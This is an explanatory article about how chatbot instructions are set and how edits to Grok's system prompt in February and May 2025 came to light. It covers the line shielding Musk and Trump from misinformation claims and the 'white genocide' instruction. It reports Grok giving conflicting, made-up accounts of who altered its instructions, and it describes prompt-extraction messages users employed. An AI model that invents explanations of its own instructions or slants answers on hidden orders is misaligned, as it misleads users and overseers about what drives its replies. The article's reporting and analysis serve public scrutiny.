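# Who changed the rules for Grok and Meta's chatbots in 2025, and how the changes came to light

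## How a chatbot's behavior is set, and who can edit it

An AI chatbot is a product built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The company behind the chatbot also shapes what it says, by writing instructions that go before every conversation and by training the model to follow rules its staff have written. People at the company can edit these instructions and rules at any time, mostly out of public view. In 2025, xAI and Meta had to answer for such edits and rules.

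### The companies and their chatbots

xAI is the artificial intelligence company of Elon Musk, who also owns the social network X. It has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026 and has since taken a new name, though xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the technical summary that came with one of its models, still treats "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" as interchangeable. Its name throughout 2025 was xAI, and xAI is the name that follows.

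Grok is the name of both xAI's chatbot and the series of language models it runs on. xAI released the chatbot in November 2023, and people use it through its own apps and website, in Tesla cars and on X.

Grok also has an account on X, @grok, that replies in public. A user tags it in a post with a question such as "is this true?", and the answer appears in the thread, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Most of these questions concern someone else's post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies inside an existing thread. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Over the three months the study covered, @grok answered about 62%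 of such posts.

Meta AI is the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Conversations with it are mostly private, so usually only the user sees a strange answer. Answers from @grok appear on a public page, where anyone can take a screenshot of them.

Meta's character chatbots run on the same apps. Each has a name and an invented personality. One internal rulebook covers both the characters and Meta AI.

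### Four layers of control

Four things decide what a deployed chatbot says, and they differ a good deal in how quickly someone can change them.

| Layer | Form | Who normally edits it | When an edit takes effect | Whether an outsider can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, guided by content standards | A rulebook, plus example answers that people write and rate | Policy staff write the rules; contractors and engineers apply them | Usually weeks or months later, with a newly trained model | No, apart from summaries |
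| System prompt | Plain text, from a few lines to many pages | Engineers and product staff | Within minutes | Only if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Upstream code | Software that assembles the text the model receives | Engineers | As soon as the new code goes live | Rarely |
| Filters | Separate programs that check messages and answers | Safety engineers | At once for a setting, later for a retrained filter | Only through what they block |

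A company first trains a model on a huge body of text and then adjusts it in smaller steps. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training shifts the model toward answers that scored well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using both steps to teach a refusal policy, first with examples that reason through the written policy, then with reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to improve the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

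Content standards are a written rulebook that sets out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the model. Meta's runs to more than 200 pages, according to a Reuters report that Dawn carried as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). A contractor checks a draft answer against the relevant rule and marks the answer acceptable or not, and that mark becomes one of many pieces of training data.

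A new line in the rulebook doesn't immediately change the live chatbot. People first have to write or rate new examples under the new rule, and engineers have to train the model on them and release the result. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* that correcting a single false fact in a model would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult".

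The slow route also involves many people. xAI's team of annotators, who label and explain data for Grok, numbered about 1,500 until layoffs in September 2025 cut it to about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Hundreds of people inside a company can read a bad rule in a content standard before it affects a single user, though they won't necessarily object, whereas only one person may have read a bad sentence in a system prompt.

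### The system prompt

The system prompt is text the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It might give the chatbot a name and tone, and list the tools it can use and the subjects it should avoid. Users normally don't see it.

The system prompt also takes precedence over the user's instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach because its system prompt forbids copyrighted material. When one company builds a product on another's model, both companies can give the model instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a supply chain in which the developer's instructions come first, then those of the company deploying the model, then the user's. xAI and Meta both develop and deploy their own chatbots, so no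 outside supplier can impose rules that they can't change.

Models learn this ranking in training, but they don't always follow it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An instruction can have too little effect or far more than its writer wanted.

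Still, the effect is strong enough for companies to rely on it for safety. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained the refusal policy. Some of its refusals therefore depended on text that an employee could delete.

An incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrates the difference in speed. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late that Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Replacing the model was relatively easy in this case because OpenAI had stored the old version and did not need to train a new one.

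Few companies let outsiders read their system prompts. One decent reason is that a published prompt can help people get around its safeguards. But secrecy also hides bad instructions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the prompts of 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction that worked against the user, such as an order never to admit to being an AI.

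xAI is one of the exceptions, having posted Grok's prompts since May 2025. Here two terms need separating. The published prompt is the version of Grok's system prompt that xAI posts online. The production prompt is the full set of instructions the live chatbot receives, and it may differ from any published version.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five official prompts for Anthropic's chatbot Claude with copies that users had extracted. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. Most of the extra text concerned tools and procedures, and in four of the five pairs the longer text contained most of the official wording. The comparison covers one company, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the extracted copies are accurate, but it suggests that a published prompt can be genuine and still be a small part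 of what the model receives.

### Upstream code and filters

Upstream code is software that assembles instructions and context before they reach the model. It fetches the thread, may add the date or search results, and selects which parts of a prompt to use. The Grok prompts published on xAI's GitHub page are mostly written in Jinja, a language for templates. A template is a text with blanks to fill in and parts that can be switched on or off. For instance, a sentence about searching the web is included only when search is on.

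Code can also add instructions. Outside developers write their own prompts when they use Grok 4 Fast through its programming interface, but xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions a fixed passage about safety policy that xAI puts at the front of the system prompt.

Instructions can also be placed outside a chatbot's system prompt, where they are harder to find. In 2025, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, speculated that a second program was reading posts on X and passing Grok a written analysis of them, as Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reported. Someone could then put instructions into that second program, and a user who obtained Grok's system prompt would find "nothing there". Fraser had no inside knowledge of xAI, but the design he described is ordinary.

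The last layer is made up of filters, which are separate programs, often small models trained to recognize one kind of material. They can stop a user's message before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trains its filters on a mix of artificial examples and real traffic, and uses Grok itself to attack them. The material they screen for includes child sexual abuse material. Such a filter catches only what its makers thought to look for, so an answer that is merely slanted or off the subject would pass.

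### What one added sentence does

Take an invented bot called @pip, which answers posts on X. A bakery has posted a photograph of a loaf, and a user underneath tags the bot with a question. Upstream code joins four pieces of text in this order:

1. The system prompt, identical for every reply: "You are Pip, a helpful assistant. Answer truthfully and briefly."
2. An instruction added by the code: "Today is March 3. Keep the reply under 450 characters."
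3. The thread: "Our sourdough, 24 hours in the making."
4. The user's post: "@pip why does it taste sour?"

The model receives all this as one text and produces a likely continuation, which will be something about bacteria in the dough making lactic and acetic acid.

Now an employee adds a sentence to the end of the first piece: "Make clear that the new tram line is over budget." The employee meant it for people who ask about trams but didn't write that down, and the model has only the text to go on. That text contains an instruction to say something about a tram line, followed by a question about bread. A plausible reply explains the acids and then the tram line's finances. The next user asks about football, and the same sentence comes before that question too.

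The wording of an instruction greatly affects how widely the model applies it. "If a user asks about the tram line, say that it is over budget" would mostly confine the damage to questions about the tram line, but the model might still apply it to questions about buses or city taxes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

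At the rates Mei and colleagues measured for @grok, some 26,000 replies would go out in the first hour after such an edit.

Off-topic replies are also a clue to which layer someone has changed. Guzdial told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, would show up only on relevant questions and would take much longer to make. But off-topic replies aren't proof, because a botched round of fine-tuning can also make a model overuse a new pattern, as Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out in the same article. Riedl also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic deliberately altered Claude so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations about other things.

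The clue also doesn't show whether the change was in the system prompt or in upstream code. If the employee had put the tram sentence into the second piece of text, the replies would look much the same, and anyone who compared the published system prompt before and after would find no difference.

### Code review, version history and GitHub

One careless line of code can break a product for everyone, so programmers use standard tools such as version history. The system that stores the code records each change as a separate entry, called a commit, with the date, the author, and the lines removed and added. If something breaks, staff can find the commit responsible and restore the earlier text.

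Another is code review, the rule that a second person must approve a change before it goes live. A company can have its software block any change that lacks this approval. It can also rely on employees to follow the rule out of habit, or let certain people skip it.

GitHub is a website where people store, share and write code, and it keeps a history of the changes. Each project has its own folder, called a repository, which the owner can keep private or make public.

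A system prompt is text, so these tools can handle it as easily as code. Patsakis and colleagues argue that prompts resemble configuration files, which hold the settings a program loads when it starts, and that companies should version and test them accordingly. Companies are not obliged to do so. If the prompt sits in an internal settings page where edits can be saved directly, one person can rewrite it, however strictly the company reviews its code.

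A public repository gives outsiders part of the same record. Neumann and colleagues used xAI's repository to trace dated additions and deletions in the @grok prompt over one week, but they could see only the history of the published prompt. As of July 2025, xAI was updating that copy by hand, according to Willison, who urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Until it did, an edit could reach users on X without appearing on GitHub.

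## February 2025: the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump

When xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, it did not yet post Grok's prompts on GitHub, so anyone who wanted to read them had to get the chatbot to recite them, which was easy. Within a week, xAI staff responded to what Grok was saying about Musk and US President Donald Trump by adding two instructions, one that xAI announced and another that it disowned.

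### The death-penalty fix

Musk introduced Grok 3 in a livestream as a "maximally truth-seeking AI", according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025). *Elon Musk's AI turns on him* (Morris, 2024) reported that an earlier version of Grok had called Musk one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X.

Grok 3 soon gave a worse answer when users asked who deserved the death penalty. It named Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender who died in jail in 2019, and if the user pointed out that Epstein was dead, it named Trump. The Verge's *Elon Musk's AI said he and Trump deserve the death penalty* reports that Grok answered "Elon Musk" when the site's reporters asked which living American deserved death solely for influence over "public discourse and technology". ChatGPT refused to name anyone when asked a similar question. Grok's stated grounds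 for naming Trump included the Capitol riot and the attempts to overturn the 2020 election, according to Deccan Herald (2025), and a data scientist's post about the answers went viral.

xAI patched the problem on Friday, February 21. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of the company and its head of engineering, called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure" and posted a screenshot of the new reply. The patch was a sentence in the system prompt. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, quotes it: if a user asks who deserves the death penalty or deserves to die, Grok should say that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice". The team meant this as a stopgap until it found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

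The sentence was an unreliable stopgap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Grok Grok* (2025) that it was absent from the prompt on February 20 and present on the 21st, and that tiny changes to the question got around it. It applied only if a user asked about the subject, and the model interpreted that condition too narrowly.

Nobody called this change unauthorized. The head of engineering had shown the result to the public, and the sentence protected everyone equally, since it told Grok not to pick anybody. But the change may also have set an example, because any xAI employee following the week's events could see that the company had quickly fixed an embarrassing answer about Musk or Trump by adding a line to the prompt.

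### The line about sources

The second addition came to light on Sunday, February 23, when an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted a line from Grok's instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat describes Walls as a user focused on AI and law.

Mashable's *Grok blocked sources accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation* (2025) reproduces a single message that got Grok to reveal the line. The message asked for the biggest disinformation spreader on X, one name only, and then told Grok to print all the instructions above about search results. Grok replied that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively but that Musk was "a notable contender". It then printed the instructions, including the line about Musk and Trump.

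Other users found the instruction without asking Grok to show its instructions. Grok 3 had a "Think" setting that displayed its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. When users turned the setting on and asked who the biggest misinformation spreader was, a reference to the instruction appeared in the chain of thought. TechCrunch reproduced this once.

Several people found the instruction, using two different methods, and Babuschkin confirmed it the same day. A single screenshot would have been weak evidence, because a chatbot can make up instructions when a user asks for them.

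In the post, which Latin Times (2025) embeds, Walls added that the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. It therefore restricted which sources Grok could rely on but did not forbid any particular answer. The model still had whatever it had learned about Musk in training, which probably explains why it called him a contender while following an instruction written to protect him.

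Grok gave much the same explanation when Walls pressed it. In the conversation published in The Insider's *Truth doesn't bend for billionaires*, it replied that it couldn't identify a single biggest spreader without "those off-limits sources". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though this one fits the answer. Walls then urged Grok to speak its mind and not be afraid to swear, and it wrote a profane message to Musk and Trump about their posts. Grok was doing what Walls had asked, though newspapers enjoyed it as a rebellion. Still, the ease with which it complied shows how little the instruction restrained it.

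TechCrunch found that Grok was mentioning Trump again by Sunday morning, and Babuschkin said that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He didn't say in the quoted posts when the employee had added it, so it could have been in place for a few hours or for most of the six days since the release. Someone who asked the question in the ordinary way during that time would have seen a vague answer and had no reason to suspect that an instruction had caused it.

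### Babuschkin's account

Babuschkin said in replies on X that an employee had added the line after seeing negative posts there. He said the employee "thought it would help" and made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and, he wrote, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said Musk "was not involved at any point".

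He did not name the employee and said the person would keep their job, according to *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025). "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes," he wrote. Mashable calls the person a former xAI employee, which seems to be a misreading of "ex-OpenAI".

The mention of OpenAI annoyed people. Musk had helped found that company and was suing it, and Babuschkin had worked there himself, as MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) points out. Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, accused xAI's management of shifting blame onto an employee.

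Babuschkin also used the episode to argue for leaving prompts readable. In a post quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread misinformation*, he wrote that xAI deliberately did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do. He said "the system is working as it should" because users had seen a bad line and xAI had removed it.

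Babuschkin's point about openness has some merit. Mowshowitz harshly criticizes the edit but credits xAI for admitting to it rather than pretending nothing had happened. But the prompts were less open than Babuschkin made them sound. The Decoder noticed that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that this line only stopped Grok from reciting its instructions when nobody had asked. Mowshowitz partly accepts this, since the line clearly didn't stop people from seeing the prompt, but he notes that xAI could have told Grok to reveal the guidelines only on request.

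In February, Grok's system prompt was "open" in the sense that xAI didn't guard it. Users could extract the current prompt, but it came without a date, an author or an earlier version to compare it with. They could also see only part of Grok's reasoning. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Musk had said xAI would hide some of Grok 3's thoughts so that rivals couldn't train their own models on them.

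Willison noted that Babuschkin's post defending readable prompts was gone from X by July 2025. That month, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version for subscribers paying $300 a month, couldn't get it to show its system prompt. Willison first thought this was a deliberate block, then acknowledged that it might be a display bug.

### Whether anyone reviewed the edit

Reports disagree on whether the edit went through code review.

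Babuschkin's posts suggest that the employee made the change without approval. In one, he says the employee asked nobody for confirmation. In another, he wishes the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation before pushing the change". Business Insider, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025), quotes him more briefly as saying that the employee "pushed the change without asking". Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user, Chet Long, replied that of course they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. VentureBeat reports the exchange but doesn't indicate that Long had inside knowledge of xAI.

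In the other version, a review took place but failed. According to Jackson, Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder likewise reports that the review process missed it before a larger update went live. Both accounts paraphrase Babuschkin, but they appeared within a day or so of the posts and agree on this point, so he probably did write something like it.

Both versions could be true. The employee could have added the sentence to a large batch of changes without asking anyone about it, and a colleague could have skimmed the batch and approved it. Babuschkin's statement that the employee hadn't asked anyone would then be true despite the approval.

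It matters which version is right because they call for different fixes. If there was no review, a single employee could rewrite Grok's instructions for everyone, and xAI needed a rule requiring a second person to approve changes. If reviewers let the line through, xAI already had that rule, and at least one other person had the chance to read a sentence shielding the company's owner and either didn't read it or saw nothing wrong with it. Adding another approval of the same sort wouldn't do much to prevent that.

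After Grok's instructions changed again in May 2025, xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". This means the process existed by May, but not necessarily that it existed in February or that anyone had to follow it.

It's also unclear whether the February edit counts as an unauthorized change, meaning one that the company says somebody made without the approval its rules required. In his quoted posts, Babuschkin regrets that the employee didn't ask, but he mentions no rule that the employee broke. The phrase "rogue employee" comes from Fortune's summary of the affair, in Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

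### Motive, and the question of Musk

The claim that Musk had no part in the edit comes only from Babuschkin, and no document or other witness has confirmed or contradicted it. Nolan and Jones both asked xAI for comment but had received no reply when they published.

Mowshowitz thinks the employee had absorbed the company's culture, guessed what Musk would want and did it unasked. He calls this "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent." He also considers the possibility that Musk or another leader demanded an immediate fix and nobody could think of a decent one in time. He has no direct evidence for either explanation. The first is compatible with everything Babuschkin wrote, because the employee could have guessed Musk's wishes without Musk being involved. If Musk gave the order, Babuschkin's denial was false and the edit was an owner-directed change, one that follows the stated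 wishes of the person who controls the company.

xAI's culture is itself disputed. According to Jones, Business Insider used internal documents and interviews with employees to report, a few days after the edit, that xAI was training Grok to push right-wing beliefs and suppress "woke" ideology. A new hire who had noticed this might have expected xAI to welcome the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

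Mowshowitz also argues that xAI is at fault whatever the employee's motive. If the employee was a newcomer who had misunderstood the company's culture, then xAI had a practice of letting such newcomers change the system prompt on their own. This objection is strongest if nobody reviewed the change. If someone did, the fault lies with the reviewers, who presumably understood the culture. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Dean Ball, who asked people to imagine the reaction if an OpenAI prompt had forbidden criticism of Joe Biden or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Few people would have accepted the explanation that a recent hire from Google had acted alone.

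### Grok's answers after the reversal

The Decoder reported in April that Grok had become more cautious on the subject, which raised the suspicion that xAI had restored the protection in a subtler form. Several journalists had tested the chatbot by then, but they worded their questions differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Date in 2025 | Tester | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
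| February 23 | TechCrunch | Mentioned Trump again |
| February 24 | Nolan | Said that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but is not "the top dog" |
| Soon after the reversal | Al-Sibai | Named Musk as a frequent choice, with caveats |
| February 25 | MacRumors | Mentioned both Musk and Trump |
| By March 3 | Jones | Named Musk "unequivocally" |
| April 13 | The Decoder | Named neither, and called the question hard to settle |

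The early tests suggest that Grok's answers did not soften right after the reversal. Al-Sibai also had Grok print its instructions, and the line about sources was gone. If Grok's answers did change, they most likely changed between early March and mid-April.

The evidence for that later change is a test by one outlet, The Decoder. It put the question to both Grok 2 and Grok 3, rephrased it and asked follow-ups, and got the cautious answer each time. The answers also cast doubt on the definition of misinformation, in terms that reminded the site of Musk's own. The Decoder concluded that xAI had probably done this on purpose. The strongest evidence is that the two models agreed, which suggests a shared cause, such as a prompt or a way of selecting search results.

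But The Decoder didn't show an instruction that would explain the answers, and it didn't report how many times it had asked. The site had warned in February that Grok's replies varied with a question's phrasing and by chance. A change in the search results could also have made both models more cautious without anyone at xAI intending it. NPR reported in July that Grok had called Musk "the top misinformation spreader on X", but gave no date for the answer, so the report can't show whether the caution lasted.

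## May 2025: the instruction about South Africa

Users found the February instruction by asking Grok a pointed question, but the next known edit was obvious from its replies. On May 14, 2025, @grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, dogs and television.

"White genocide" here means the unfounded claim that white South African farmers are the victims of a campaign of racial murder. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, and Trump have both promoted the claim. Many of Grok's replies also mentioned "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers.

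### From the edit to the explanation

xAI later put the edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, or 6:15 a.m. in New York. (The company wrote "PST", though California was on daylight time. Reporters took it to mean the local clock.) Users noticed the odd replies that afternoon, according to The New York Times' *Employee’s Change Caused xAI’s Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025). That leaves nearly six hours, at least, before the complaints began to pile up. The change may have reached the live bot gradually, or people who got a strange paragraph about South Africa may simply have scrolled on.

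A baseball account asked Grok for the season statistics of Gunnar Henderson of the Baltimore Orioles. Grok gave a figure and then went straight on to farm murders and the song, 404 Media reported. Another user asked it to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did, then brought up South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" The reply she described to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), began with white genocide.

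Golbeck's test is useful because most of the original replies were gone by Wednesday afternoon, according to the Daily Beast. After that, the public had mainly screenshots, which are easy to fake. Landymore warned in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that he couldn't verify all of them. But reporters had also seen the behavior themselves, and CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) describes getting the same kind of answer from several accounts.

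The off-topic replies stopped within hours. xAI gave the time of the edit to the quarter hour but did not say when it was reversed or how many of these replies Grok had posted. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then posted a statement on the evening of Thursday, May 15.

xAI's explanation came at most 42 hours and 35 minutes after the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), which quotes the statement, is timestamped 4:50 a.m. UTC on May 16, or 9:50 p.m. Pacific on May 15. If "Thursday evening" means 6 p.m. in New York at the earliest, the explanation came at least 35 hours and 45 minutes after the edit.

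### Why one topic turned up everywhere

The replies look like those of the invented bot with the tram line, probably because, as with that bot, nobody had limited the added instruction to questions about its subject.

Chatbots normally vary what they write, but these replies kept making nearly identical points whatever the user had posted. Golbeck concluded from this that someone had "hard-coded" a response and had made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended. xAI then confirmed in its statement that the change was to the bot's prompt, so it is unlikely that the cause was a botched round of fine-tuning, the alternative Mark Riedl had raised.

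xAI did not publish the added text. The best candidate for it comes from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor who got Grok to print what it called the "verbatim" instruction. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) quotes much of it. It opens with "When responding to queries" and tells Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real. It goes on to ask for skepticism toward mainstream accounts that dismiss the narrative, and for this perspective to appear "even if the query is unrelated".

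Tufekci thinks whoever wrote the instruction wanted a narrow answer for questions about racial violence in South Africa and got the first four words wrong. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the clause about unrelated queries. If that clause was in the real instruction, the writer asked for exactly the replies that users got and made no mistake in the wording. It's hard to see why anyone would ask for that. Grok may have generated a false clause to explain its earlier replies. Tufekci warned that the whole text could be a fabrication.

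Colin Fraser, the Meta data scientist who suspected a second program behind the replies, also doubted that the wording was real. He thought Grok had pieced together a description of roughly what had happened. As support for his theory, he cited several replies in which Grok mentioned a "Post Analysis" it had received along with the user's post. In another reply, quoted in NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), Grok referred to accepting the claims as real "based on the provided facts", which would also fit Fraser's theory. xAI's word "prompt" could cover text that upstream code adds.

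Grok followed the instruction, whatever it was, only in part. The New York Times described Grok as falsely insisting that a genocide was under way, and some replies came close to that. Asked a despairing question about the state of the world, Grok brought up the white genocide "which I am instructed to accept as real". But in the Henderson reply it noted that official data attributes the murders to broader crime, and in its answer about HBO's name changes it professed skepticism of "both narratives". As in February, an added instruction did not erase what Grok had learned in training.

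### Grok's accounts of its own instructions

Reporters and users naturally asked Grok what was going on, and it gave them a series of incompatible answers.

On Wednesday, Grok's answer to CNBC was that it had apparently been instructed to address the topic, and that the likely source of the instruction "aligns with Elon Musk's influence". By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote any such thing. In a long apology from Grok that Fortune published the same day, the explanation was a directive from "my creators at xAI". In its reply to CNN, the explanation was its own failure to "pivot away" from a wrong topic once it had raised it. On Friday, after xAI's statement, Grok's explanation was a rogue employee.

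A model can sometimes recite an instruction correctly, as Grok did in February. But an instruction doesn't normally include its author's name or the reason for the change, so anything Grok wrote about those was a guess. It could have based that guess on X users' posts and news reports about its own behavior, which it cited in its replies to CNBC.

The apology in Fortune is detailed and sounds like a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the shorter replies from Wednesday. In the apology, Grok described the problem as already fixed, so the instruction had presumably been removed from its prompt by then, and Grok most likely took the story from the coverage. Grok produced the Wednesday replies while the instruction was probably still in place, and several users got similar wording. Those replies aren't independent of one another, though, because a bot that reads X can repeat its own earlier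 replies.

### xAI's statement

xAI's post, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, is short. The company wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated xAI's policies and values. xAI said it had carried out a thorough investigation. It did not name the topic.

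xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, starting immediately, so that the public could review every change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, since someone had "circumvented" the existing code review. It also promised to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

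The second promise relates most directly to the cause. If someone could get around the review, either xAI's software did not enforce the rule or certain people could override it. The company didn't say which, or how the new checks would work. It promised only that "employees" would be unable to skip review, which leaves open whether Musk could.

Someone on the monitoring team reading Grok's replies that morning would have seen the problem hours before X users complained, though the team could not have stopped the edit at 3:15 a.m. Platformer called the team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, assuming xAI followed through.

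xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompt got a cautious welcome. The researcher DiResta had just drafted a call for companies to publish their system prompts and record each version when xAI made its announcement. She said it could be a positive step or "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. The Decoder pointed out that a company can steer a chatbot without changing its system prompt, and that Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation had softened in April although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those other ways of steering a chatbot too.

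### Where "rogue employee" came from

xAI's statement does not contain the phrase "rogue employee". Strictly, it doesn't even attribute the edit to an employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* noticed how the wording avoids any mention of who did it. The New York Times and the Associated Press both reported that xAI had blamed an employee, which is a fair reading of the promise to stop employees from bypassing review, but it is still a reading.

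The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok. After xAI posted its statement, a user asked the bot whether it had been put in a timeout, and it answered that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". CNN reported on Friday that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", but it quotes only Grok's reply for those words. NDTV (2025) did the same. Fortune had already used the expression for the February edit, so Grok may have picked it up from earlier coverage.

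Grok had first used the phrase "rogue employee" as a joke. Within days, it generated a reply, quoted by Futurism (2025), claiming that xAI itself had attributed the error to a rogue employee.

Grok also told one user that the rogue was unlikely to be Musk and was probably "some overzealous coder trying to make a point". It told a Rolling Stone writer that Musk wouldn't need to sneak around. The second remark is a reasonable argument, but anyone could make it, and Grok had no way of knowing who was responsible.

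Fortune asked xAI who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction, and CNN asked whether the company had suspended or fired the person responsible and whether it would identify them. Neither had received an answer when it published its story. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. None of this coverage names the person. In July a congressional task force wrote to xAI about Grok and antisemitism and asked for written answers by August 11. The first question in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) is about the company's processes for preventing hate speech, not about who had edited the prompt.

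### A lone employee, an order or a clumsy patch

While the replies were still circulating, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that they seemed like "buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". He hoped he was wrong, because he didn't want owners to editorialize through their chatbots on the fly. Matthew Guzdial similarly told 404 Media that someone had rolled the change out "quickly and haphazardly".

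The patch theory is the best-supported explanation, but it only covers how the edit went wrong, not who decided to make it. Either an employee acting alone or an engineer following an order from Musk could have written a clumsy patch.

The argument that the edit was ordered rests on its timing, which Gizmodo describes in the most detail. On May 13, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road and added the words "So many crosses". The original poster had said that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorate murdered farmers of any race. The edit came the next morning. Grok had also corrected Musk's posts on the subject in March, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

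The hour of the edit led to jokes about Musk's sleeping habits. Gizmodo notes that he was traveling in the Middle East with Trump, and that 3:15 a.m. in California was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. The hour is therefore no reason to doubt that he was involved, but it isn't evidence that he was, since some of xAI's engineers presumably work at night.

In 2023, Platformer reported that Musk had engineers change X's ranking algorithm after a post by President Biden got more views than his own. That makes it easier to believe that Musk also ordered the change to Grok. Gizmodo leans toward that explanation for this reason, but concedes that it has no proof and that staff may have seen Grok correcting their boss and decided to help him.

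On Monday, May 12, Trump announced the arrival of the first white South Africans his administration had accepted as refugees, a group that CNN put at 59 people. The refugee program is consistent with every explanation of the instruction. It could suggest a political motive, but the news also led a great many people to argue about South Africa on X and ask @grok to settle their disputes, so an xAI employee who wanted to adjust the bot's answers that week would have come across the subject without any prompting from Musk.

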